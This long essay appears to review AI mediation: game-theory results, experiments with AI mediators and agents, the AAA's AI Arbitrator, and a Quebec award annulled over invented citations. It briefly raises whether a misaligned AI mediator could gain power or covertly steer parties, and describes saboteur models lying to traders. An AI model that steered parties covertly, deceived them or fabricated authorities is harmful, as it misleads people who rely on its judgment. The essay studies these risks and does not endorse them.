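The case for promoting mediators, the case for selecting designs and the case for avoiding intermediaries differ partly over values, such as who ought to hold power. They also depend on disputed facts:

1. How much of the benefit of mediation remains when the parties can refuse the result? If most of it requires a binding decision, the right to refuse does little to justify promoting the useful versions.
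2. Do people reach more or better agreements with an AI mediator than they do alone or with a human one? Experiments with a comparison group could show this.
3. Do parties really refuse bad proposals, and do services that begin by suggesting settlements stay that way? The history of online dispute services may show how often advice turns into automatic payment.
4. How often do agreements made through a shared intermediary harm outsiders, and does secrecy make this more likely?
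5. Do intermediaries come to favour their owners, their payers or their most frequent users? If they do, it matters how long the others take to notice and whether they can leave.
6. Can the parties detect a mediator that steers them? Researchers could give a mediator a hidden bias and see who finds it.
7. When many parties depend on one intermediary, how much damage can a failure or a government order do, and have audits and competitors limited it in the past?
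8. Would a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, gain more power as a mediator than in other work?
9. How much of the trust can technical safeguards replace, and at what cost? Szabo's objection loses much of its force against a mediator that can't leak or cheat.
10. Do careful early designs influence the products that companies later sell? Forethought's case for building now depends on it.

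## How much a mediator can achieve without power to bind the parties

Whether a mediator needs power over the parties depends on what is keeping them from a good outcome. Advice can be enough if they only need to coordinate, but it achieves nothing if each would gain by breaking its word. When the obstacle is private information, whether advice is enough varies from case to case, and game theorists have worked out several cases exactly.

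### Advice that each party can ignore

Suppose the oven maker's fitters and the bakery's vans both need the loading bay on the same morning. Each firm can wait or go ahead. If both wait, they share the bay with a small delay, and if both go ahead, they block each other all day. The bakery's payoff is again listed first.

| | Oven maker waits | Oven maker goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
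| **Bakery goes ahead** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator could help with three cards. The first card's instructions are for both firms to wait. On each of the other two, one firm is to go ahead and the other is to wait. She draws a card at random and privately gives each firm only its own instruction. A firm told to go ahead knows the other is waiting, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of the 6 it would get by waiting. A firm told to wait can't tell which of two cards she drew. Waiting gives it 6 or 2, an average of 4, while going ahead gives it 7 or 0, an average of 3.5, so it waits. Each firm averages 5, compared with about 4.7, the most they can get on equal terms without her.

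The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a private recommendation and does best by following it, provided the others follow theirs. The plan depends on secrecy, because a firm that knew both had been told to wait would go ahead.

In a communication equilibrium, which Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson developed in the 1980s, the mediator also collects confidential reports from the players before advising them. No player can gain by lying to her, disobeying her advice, or doing both.

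Neither kind of advice works in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the mediator advises the bakery to keep its promise, and the bakery thinks the oven maker will keep its own with probability p. Keeping the promise gives the bakery 2p on average, while breaking it gives 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Breaking is better by 1 whatever p is, so nothing the mediator reveals or hides about the oven maker can change the bakery's choice. The same is true for the oven maker, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to break their promises. Confidential reports don't help either, because the firms already know everything relevant.

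Dafoe and colleagues thought cheap talk plausibly favours cooperation because a party can ignore it. Here, because the parties can ignore the mediator, she can neither harm nor help them.

### A mediator that moves for the players

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies delegated mediators, which move for the players who choose to hand over their decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each firm can then keep its promise, break it, or delegate the choice to the mediator. A simple plan for the mediator is to keep both promises if both firms delegate, and to break the promise of a firm that delegates alone.

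| | Oven maker delegates | Oven maker keeps its promise | Oven maker breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bakery keeps its promise** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bakery breaks its promise** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the oven maker does, the bakery gets at least as much by delegating as by doing anything else. If the oven maker also delegates, the bakery gets more by delegating than by breaking its promise. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. Delegating carries no risk, because a firm that delegates alone never ends up keeping its promise while the other cheats.

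But mutual promise-breaking is still an equilibrium. If the bakery expects the oven maker to break its promise, it expects to get 1 whether or not it delegates, so it has no reason to delegate. The mediator makes the good outcome possible and easy to choose but doesn't guarantee it. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did not always reach it.

The method extends well beyond this game. Tewolde and colleagues state a theorem for games in which everyone moves once and at the same time. If some combination of moves is better for every player than an existing equilibrium, a suitable mediator can make the better payoffs an equilibrium too. The mediator can play the better combination if everyone delegates, and play the old equilibrium moves for the rest if one player stays out. For larger groups, Monderer and Tennenholtz set a stronger requirement, that no set of players can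 do better by leaving together, and showed that mediators can meet it in many settings.

All of this depends on the mediator making the firms' moves for them. If each firm could take its decision back after learning that both had delegated, it would face the original Prisoner's Dilemma and break its promise. So a firm's consent to enter has to be final. The mediator also needs practical control over what the firms promised. The bakery can give the mediator access to the account that pays the instalments, but the mediator can't send the oven maker's engineers out to service an oven.

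If the firms instead each make a conditional commitment, the two commitments may not settle what happens. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that if both firms commit to match each other, the commitments fit two outcomes equally well: both firms keep their promises, or both break them. Other pairs of commitments fit no outcome, as when two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. A delegated mediator avoids both problems because a single plan covers both players.

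### When neither side knows what the other would accept

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Now suppose the bakery wants to sell its old oven to a café. The oven is worth between 0 and 100,000 euros to each of them, with every figure equally likely, and each knows only its own figure. They should trade whenever the café values the oven more than the bakery does.

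Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can ensure, without an outside subsidy, that a buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, if both act in their own interest and either can decline to take part after learning their own value. The theorem applies when the two private values are independent and can vary continuously, and neither side is certain to value the object more.

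The difficulty is that getting honest reports takes money. A mediator can remove the café's reason to understate its value by charging it the figure the bakery reports, since the café's own report then doesn't affect the price. Likewise, the bakery has no reason to exaggerate if it receives the café's figure. But if the oven is worth 70,000 euros to the café and 40,000 to the bakery, the café pays 40,000 and the bakery receives 70,000. Somebody has to supply the missing 30,000, which is the entire gain from the trade. Better-designed procedures need a smaller subsidy, but they always need some.

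Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example lets the two trade only when the café's value exceeds the bakery's by at least 25,000 euros, a quarter of the range. The average gain is about 14,100 euros (9/64 of the range), compared with 16,700 euros (1/6) if every worthwhile trade went through. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the lost trades are the least valuable.

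A mediator can reach this limit with two sealed envelopes. Each side writes down a price, and if the café's bid is at least the bakery's demand, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a café that values the oven at 60,000 euros bids about 48,300, and a bakery that values it at 40,000 demands about 51,700. They don't trade, although a trade would have gained them 20,000 euros in total.

At that point both would like to try again. But if they had expected a second attempt, they would have bid more cautiously in the first. The mediator therefore has to refuse to reopen the talks, which requires some firmness but no power to impose a price.

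The theorem limits arbitrators as much as mediators, since the power to impose a price doesn't remove the need to get honest figures from people who were free to stay away. It helps to get both sides' consent before they learn their own figures. The subsidised procedure above costs an average of 16,700 euros, and at that stage each side expects to gain that much from it. Both would then be willing to pay an entry fee of about 8,300 euros, and the fees would cover the subsidy on average. A bakery that already knows the oven is worth 95,000 euros to it expects to gain only about 125 euros, so it would refuse to pay. This is an argument for clauses that firms sign long before a dispute, though it assumes they can foresee the kind of dispute they will have.

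According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many later papers found that trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that getting owners to take part can cost less when they trade several different assets that partly substitute for each other. A mediator may therefore have an easier job when there are several items to bargain over than when there is only a single oven to sell.

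### Where an arbitrator does better

Two models compare mediation with arbitration, and they reach different conclusions. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009), one party knows something and the other has to act on it. Suppose the bakery must decide how much to spend on repairs. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12,000 euros, and only the oven maker's technician knows it. He wants the bakery to spend 3,000 euros more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount it prefers.

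If the technician only says whether the oven needs more or less than 2,000 euros of work, he won't always be honest. The bakery would spend 1,000, the middle of the lower range, if he said "less", and 7,000 if he said "more". When the oven needs 1,200, the technician wants the bakery to spend 4,200, which is closer to 7,000 than to 1,000, so he says "more".

The best mediator solves this by adding noise. When the technician privately reports "less", she recommends 3,000. When he reports "more", she recommends 7,000 nine times out of ten and 3,000 otherwise. The bakery can then no longer be sure that a recommendation of 3,000 means the oven needs little work. The average need behind that recommendation is 3,000, so the bakery follows it. The technician with the 1,200 euro repair now prefers 3,000 to a probable 7,000, so he reports truthfully. Both sides gain because the mediator sometimes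 recommends 3,000 after hearing "more".

An arbitrator does better still. The best arbitration rule binds the bakery to spend whatever the technician names, up to 9,000 euros. If the oven needs 5,000, the technician names 8,000. The bakery can work out the true need and would like to spend only that, but it has given up the right to. With the range again scaled to 1, the bakery's average loss is 1/12 if it hears nothing, 1/16 with the mediator and 1/24 with the arbitrator, so the mediator delivers half of the arbitrator's improvement. The technician is also better off under arbitration.

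How much a third party adds depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. If the technician wanted at most 1,500 euros of extra spending, two rounds of direct conversation would do as well as the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator when the figure is between 1,500 and 6,000 euros. Above 6,000, communication is useless even with an arbitrator.

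### Where a mediator does as well

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two states that both claim something worth 100, such as an oil field, and a war would destroy part of it. Each state is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model in a case where strong and weak are equally likely and war reduces the 100 to 70. A strong state gets all 70 in a war against a weak one, while equals get 35 each. A strong state therefore expects 52.5 from war and will turn down an even split if it learns nothing about its opponent.

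The third party hears each state's report in private. For these numbers, the plans that make war least likely are as follows.

| Reports | Arbitrator | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 62.5 to the strong state, 37.5 to the weak one | 70 and 30 five times in eight, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each half the time, otherwise no settlement | 50 each half the time, otherwise no settlement |

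A mediator can't use the split in the arbitrator's middle row, because a state offered 62.5 can infer that its opponent is weak and would rather fight for 70. Instead, the mediator sometimes offers that state 70 and sometimes 50, for an average of 62.5. When a strong state is offered 50, the chance that its opponent is weak is 3 in 7, and war would also bring it 50 on average, so it loses nothing on average by accepting. Peace holds 87.5% of the time under either plan, and each state's expected payoff is the same under both. Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator always does as well as an arbitrator in their model.

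The mediator must withhold information about the opponent's strength to achieve this result. If the states exchange messages directly, peace holds only 80% of the time in the best truthful equilibrium. Forethought favoured open facilitation because conspirators would find it less useful, and this model quantifies how much that choice reduces the chance of peace. Private meetings are common in practice, and *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties.

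The mediator must also be willing to quit. If she always looked for a settlement, every weak state would claim to be strong. Under her plan, a weak state expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or lies, because a lie might leave it in a war it would lose. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who can't commit to quitting does worse, because the states won't agree to use her. A company that earns a fee for each settlement would be tempted to make one more offer, and customers who expected this would have less reason to be honest. Publishing the mediator's program could help if customers could verify that the company was running it.

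The result is also limited to an impartial mediator with no information or money of her own, whereas real mediators in wars are sometimes biased. The private information must concern strength, which affects what both sides would get from fighting. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage in shuttle diplomacy over direct talks when each state's private information was its own cost of war.

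The two models probably disagree because refusal has different consequences in each. A state that rejects the mediator's offer has to fight an opponent whose strength it doesn't know. The bakery can ignore a repair recommendation without penalty and spend whatever it now thinks best, so the mediator can only recommend what the bakery would choose anyway. If so, the power to bind matters most when a party can safely reject the mediator's proposal and still use what it learned from the process.

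### The same mediator in a laboratory

Casella and colleagues had a computer mediate by following the optimal plan, which they showed everyone on a screen. Most of their 144 participants were students. Confidentiality made participants more honest, as the theory predicts. Weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the computer and 31% in direct talks. But peace was no more common, at 55% with the computer and 57% in direct talks. When other participants acted as mediators and chose their own recommendations, the peace rate fell to 50%.

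Many of the failures came from offers of 50 to strong players. In theory, a strong player does equally well by accepting 50 or fighting, but only if everybody tells the truth. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player offered 50 is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. Strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of these offers. Most players' mistakes reduced their own payoffs only a little, but together they led to many more conflicts.

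If a mediator's plan never hid who was strong, a few lies would not give honest strong players a reason to reject its offers. With the same numbers, though, such a plan should keep the peace only 80% of the time, and the experiment gives limited support even for that. In other sessions only a third of the players were strong, so the optimal plan did not need to hide who was strong and should have kept the peace 78% of the time. It did so 46% of the time, compared with 49% for direct talks.

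## Whether AI mediators help in experiments

The computer mediator that Casella and colleagues tested followed a fixed plan and could recommend only a few ways of dividing the money. A language model can follow a dispute as it develops, choose when to speak and suggest terms that neither side had considered. This might help in ways that the game theory leaves out, because it assumes the parties already know every possible settlement. Researchers have tested AI mediators with people in a staged dispute, and delegated mediators with AI agents.

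### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thought the wrong one had arrived. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They negotiated over the refund, the two reviews and any apologies by typed chat. After eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away.

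Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and the rest had none. The human mediators were crowd workers with no professional training, who earned a bonus only if the two sides settled. The AI mediator was GPT-5. A smaller model processed each message and activated GPT-5 when it classified the talks as needing help.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
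| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI group did best, but if mediators made no difference, gaps this large would still appear about half the time (p = 0.53). With so few disputes, the figures are compatible, relative to having no mediator, with anything from a 25-point fall in failed talks to an 11-point rise. Reliably detecting a difference of 7 points would take about 800 disputes in each group.

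The buyer was always an AI system, GPT-4o, and the sellers learned this only afterwards. Either side could walk out, so the failure rate depends partly on how readily GPT-4o walked out. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

The effect on the sellers' mood was clearer. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each message for emotions such as anger and compassion. After the AI mediator spoke, the average score for negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Angry people may calm down without help, so Hale and Gratch had the smaller model mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have called for a mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points or after the human mediators' messages.

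But the negative score combines anger, fear and sadness. Hale and Gratch found that GPT-4.1's labels agreed moderately with human ratings of anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all with ratings of sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The finding therefore depends on the anger scores, and the difference between the groups on anger alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The AI mediator also made more concrete suggestions. It proposed a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it asked whether the buyer would post a brief apology if the seller took down the review that day and gave a 20% store credit. A human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise somewhat. Hale and Gratch note that the AI behaved more like an evaluative mediator, although they had told it only to be neutral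 and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

Trade-offs can raise the combined score because the two sides valued the issues differently. Each side had 100 points to divide among the issues. The AI buyer put 57 on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The average seller put 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. Leaving the other issues aside, if the seller refuses a refund and the review stays up, the buyer gets 14 points and the seller gets 39, a total of 53. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer withdraws the review, the buyer gets 57 and the seller gets 30, a total of 87.

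Some sellers' priorities left more room for such exchanges than others'. Where there was more room, pairs with an AI mediator tended to score more points in total than pairs with a human one, but this result was also marginal (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch made this comparison only between AI and human mediators, so we can't tell from it whether an AI mediator finds better deals than the parties would alone.

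Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points. That removes much of the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, since a real mediator has to get this information from people who may gain by hiding it. The experiment therefore tests how well a mediator uses the parties' priorities once it has them. Even these priorities weren't very stable, since when the sellers stated them again after the dispute, their new answers were only moderately correlated with the original ones (0.58).

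### Statements that a group can endorse

An older and much larger experiment tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on an easier job, drafting statements that people with different opinions might all endorse. Its developers built it on Chinchilla, a language model that is now well out of date, according to the review *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Their paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), reports on 5,734 participants.

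People in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted several group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them, based on that person's opinion. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts. The participants ranked the leading ones, wrote criticisms of the winner and ranked a revised set. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

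Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election, which counts only how each person would rank the drafts. They warn that also counting strength of feeling might reward people for exaggerating.

Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those by human mediators. Overall, just over 56% preferred the AI's version, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The AI also took only seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. This difference in speed may matter more than quality if thousands of groups want a mediator.

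The AI-mediated process left the groups less divided, but reading each other's opinions alone did not. Something about the statement, or about criticising it, seems to have changed people's minds. The result can't show whether they understood each other better or just found the statement persuasive.

One fear is that a system searching for wide agreement will leave out minority opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minorities more weight than their numbers alone would. Whether that is fair depends on what one wants from the process. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could give the minority more weight by changing the voting rule, so the balance is partly the designer's decision.

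Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the philosophical criticism that Habermas never proposed steering discussion towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. A Communications of the ACM blog post, *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine also does not correct a group's factual errors. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system gives participants no information and assumes they are already informed.

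For mediating disputes, the more important limit is that participants in the experiment could endorse a statement without giving anything up, such as paying a refund or withdrawing a claim. A bakery and an oven maker might both endorse a paragraph on the importance of clear specifications and still disagree about the 100,000 euros.

Later work tries to extend the idea to more people. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, describe a mediator that suggests compromise texts to two groups at a time until a majority supports one. They test it in simulations that assume the mediator knows every participant's ideal text.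 A real mediator would have to learn this by asking, as with the points in the jersey dispute.

### Experts who judge the mediator's work

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan et al., 2024) compared language models with people as mediators in 50 written disputes. Both the models and the people chose a type of intervention and wrote a message to the parties, and evaluators compared the results without knowing which came from a model. They rated the models' choice of intervention as good as or better than the human one in 62% of cases, and the models' message as good as or better in 84%. Both figures include ties, so the models were rated better less often than these percentages suggest. No disputants replied to the messages, so the study can't measure whether they worked.

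In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), people who had passed a national qualifying exam for lawyers judged whether simulated mediations were realistic, but language models played both the disputants and the mediator. Hale and Gratch say that high-stakes professional use would first require a comparison with trained mediators. Until someone makes that comparison in live disputes with real money at stake, the results from experiments with people mostly concern whether an AI can write more helpful messages than a novice.

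### AI agents that hand over their moves

The experiments on AI agents used delegated mediators. In the CoopEval experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, these mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation. Mediators averaged 0.695 out of 1 and contracts averaged 0.801 across four games, each with its own temptation to defect.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the games included a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over more money and the other decides whether to share what it earns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both would do well at 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which pushes both down to 2. In the public goods game, three players pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, so each player gets back only half of what it puts in.

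The averages look different when the games are separated. The results below put the payoffs for each game on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

| Game | No help | Delegated mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Nearly all of the advantage of contracts over mediators comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the two-player games, mediators and contracts did about equally well. A mediator may be harder to use with more people, because full cooperation requires everyone to delegate. If so, this matters for disputes with many parties, but one three-player game is weak evidence.

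The agents had to design the mediator themselves. Each proposed one, they all voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The success rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could vote for it.

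The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, varied widely in how well they used the mediator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85 with a mediator, while GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored 0.24. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Qwen3-30B, a small model, also often failed to delegate. Small mistakes had also held back the people in Casella and colleagues' experiment.

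Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn the most. Without a mediator or contracts, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because the more cooperative models died out. With a mediator it rose to 1.000, and with contracts to 0.999. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points, so the results suggest that capable agents will make good use of such a mediator even if they are entirely selfish.

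The result depends on a mediator that can't cheat. The mediator was a short public rule that the experimenters' software carried out exactly. It had no private information, no owner with interests of its own, and no discretion once the agents had chosen the rule. The scores therefore measure how much agents gain from a mediator they can rely on completely, but they are not evidence that the agents could rely on a language model that receives their private information and runs on someone else's computers.

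### A market with saboteurs

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put a similar mediator in a more realistic setting. They had 18 copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. When an agent received an offer, it could accept, refuse, or take the goods and give nothing back. From round 51, Ng and Shen added saboteurs that always cheated, and by round 151 there were 16 of them.

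Here too, the agents voted on the mediator's rules, and it was free to use. Both sides could delegate a trade to it, and then neither could cheat. Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with the mediator, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk and remember who had cheated them. They earned 1,352 when agents could cut ties with cheats, and only 1,130 with contracts.

The mediator helped much less than in the CoopEval experiments. The gain over the market without one was 29%, and only 13% in the first 50 rounds, before the saboteurs arrived. This is probably because these agents met the same partners repeatedly and could see how each had behaved, which already gave them a reason to be honest. In CoopEval, the agents without help met only once. A mediator adds most when the parties won't deal with each other again, as when the bakery buys a single oven from a firm it will never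 use again.

The poor result for contracts also conflicts with CoopEval. Ng and Shen blame the procedure, which required an agent to propose a contract, wait for a signature and then deliver. Many contracts expired or were refused, and despite a penalty, agents broke 21% of those that came due. In CoopEval, the payments took effect automatically once everyone had accepted. It seems that how a contract works can matter more than whether agents have contracts or a mediator.

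Ng and Shen then tried to break the market with language-model saboteurs, whose instructions they rewrote six times. The strongest version sent honest traders private messages that cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. It also flooded them with tempting offers. The messages and offers together reduced the honest traders' earnings by 13%, but the market kept working.

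These figures all come from one run per condition, which is a serious weakness. The first set of saboteur instructions apparently increased the honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs accidentally gave the others more chances to trade, but chance might also produce a change that large. If so, neither the 13% loss nor the mediator's 15% lead over cutting ties with cheats means much. The mediator's larger lead over plain talk is more credible, but it also needs repeating.

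The saboteurs lied to the traders and wasted their time. None of the six versions attacked the mediator, which was part of the simulation's software and beyond their reach.

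## From suggested settlements to binding AI decisions

The sellers in the jersey experiment could ignore the AI mediator's suggestions. Since November 2025, two firms in a building dispute have been able to ask an AI system to draft a binding decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations and mediations, calls this service the AI Arbitrator. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award. The AAA also offers the system's analysis as a non-binding forecast.

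### A forecast for one side

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the forecasting service, the Resolution Simulator, in March. It gives one party a simulated decision in a documents-only dispute, which an arbitrator can decide from written material without a hearing. The oven maker could upload its contract and emails and see how an arbitrator might rule, without the bakery's agreement or knowledge.

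The oven maker can ignore the forecast and lose only the time and money it spent on it. But a wrong forecast, like a wrong opinion from an evaluative mediator, could lead it to settle for too little. It can protect itself by getting a second opinion before it signs, and it has good reason to, because the simulator works from only one side's papers.

Parties can also use the forecast to prepare for a binding decision. In *Arbitration* (2026), the law firm Dechert recommends testing submissions on the simulator and writing them so that an AI system can easily read them. A firm could go further and rewrite its case until the simulator ruled in its favour, then file that version with the AI Arbitrator. Its opponent could do the same, though a firm with many disputes would get more practice.

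### How the AI Arbitrator reaches an award

The AI Arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, but not those that depend on whether a witness is believable. The bakery's quarrel over its oven probably wouldn't qualify either. The service is meant for cases such as one where the builder of the bakery's new loading bay claims an unpaid 12,000 euros and the bakery replies that the work doesn't match the plans.

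The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, which were annotated, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). Arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it. The parties exchange written submissions in cycles of ten business days. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describe the steps, each of which leaves the parties with less control over the result.

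| Step | What a party can still do |
|---|---|
| One firm asks to use the service | Decline, unless it has already agreed; the case then goes to ordinary AAA arbitration |
| Both firms submit their cases, and the AI system summarises them | Correct the summaries |
| The system selects a human arbitrator | Object to the choice |
| The system summarises the whole dispute | Send comments to the arbitrator |
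| The system analyses the main issues and drafts an award | Nothing, because the parties see neither document |
| The arbitrator revises the draft and issues the award | Ask a court to set it aside on narrow grounds |

A firm that declines at the first step loses only the promised savings. After that, the parties can correct what goes into the system, but they can't reply to its reasoning. A losing party who never sees the draft can't tell whether the arbitrator thought the case through again or simply signed, although the AAA says the platform is not a black box and the parties can check the summaries.

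The human arbitrator is therefore the main safeguard against a bad draft. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er says that the arbitrator's job changes from deciding a case afresh to criticising a machine's reasoning. He also warns that 1,500 past awards carry their writers' biases, and that a system trained on them may undervalue new legal arguments. An arbitrator with the same biases may not notice these problems in a draft.

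The AAA could help settle the matter by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome in the draft, but that figure would be hard to interpret because the arbitrator sees the system's analysis before reaching a conclusion. The trial Forethought suggested, in which a human arbitrator decides the same case separately, would be more informative.

As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator hadn't issued its first award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). That month, Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that many lawyers liked the idea but didn't want to go first. No later count of awards appears to be public. The AAA had planned to extend the service beyond construction cases during 2026, but in November Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits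 On AI Use* (2026) still described it as limited to those cases.

The AAA says the service is 20% to 25% faster than ordinary documents-only arbitration and 35% to 45% cheaper. The service had produced no awards by March, so these figures probably come from tests. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government, for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a reduction of 40% to 50%, which doesn't fit well with the claim of 20% to 25%.

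A Canadian competitor gives its AI system a larger role. ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR in August for disputes over small sums, with a fixed fee and a promise to finish within two months. The system finds the facts, applies the law and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before releasing the award. The AAA insists that its human arbitrators decide every case, but the two services may differ less in practice than this suggests, because in both a person reviews an award that an AI system wrote.

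### When a court will undo an award

If the builder wins and the bakery won't pay, a court will normally enforce the award unless one of a few exceptions applies. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, misbehaved or was biased. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

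A Canadian case tested these limits in 2026. A care centre in Montreal claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from the regional health authority for places it had kept available. Their agreement gave the centre 90 days to file a formal notice of disagreement, but the centre took nearly three years. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the notice was late. The centre and its trade association asked Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and the court responded very differently to their two arguments in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

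They argued first that he had got the law wrong, because Quebec doesn't allow contracts to shorten the legal time limit for a claim. The court rejected this argument because it could review whether the result clashed with fundamental principles, but not whether the reasoning was right. It noted that even a "legally tenuous" decision is safe from review. In any case, an appeal court had already upheld a similar notice deadline in a construction contract.

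Their second argument was that Jeanniot had not written the decision himself. None of the legal authorities cited in the award existed, including three court judgments and an article attributed to a real professor. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), Jeanniot later said that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for supporting authorities, which he didn't check. The court concluded that he had probably delegated part of the decision. It annulled the award and told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days.

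The centre won because of how the arbitrator had worked, even though his result may well have been correct. If he had misread the law himself, the award would have stood. An English court might have been less willing to intervene. Mayer Brown explains that English law also requires "substantial injustice", which means the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity. If the missed deadline would have defeated the claim anyway, the false citations might not have been enough to overturn the award.

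A rule against delegation protects the parties only if they can prove that delegation happened. The invented citations made it easy to prove in Quebec, but an AI system that cited real cases and misread the contract would leave no such evidence.

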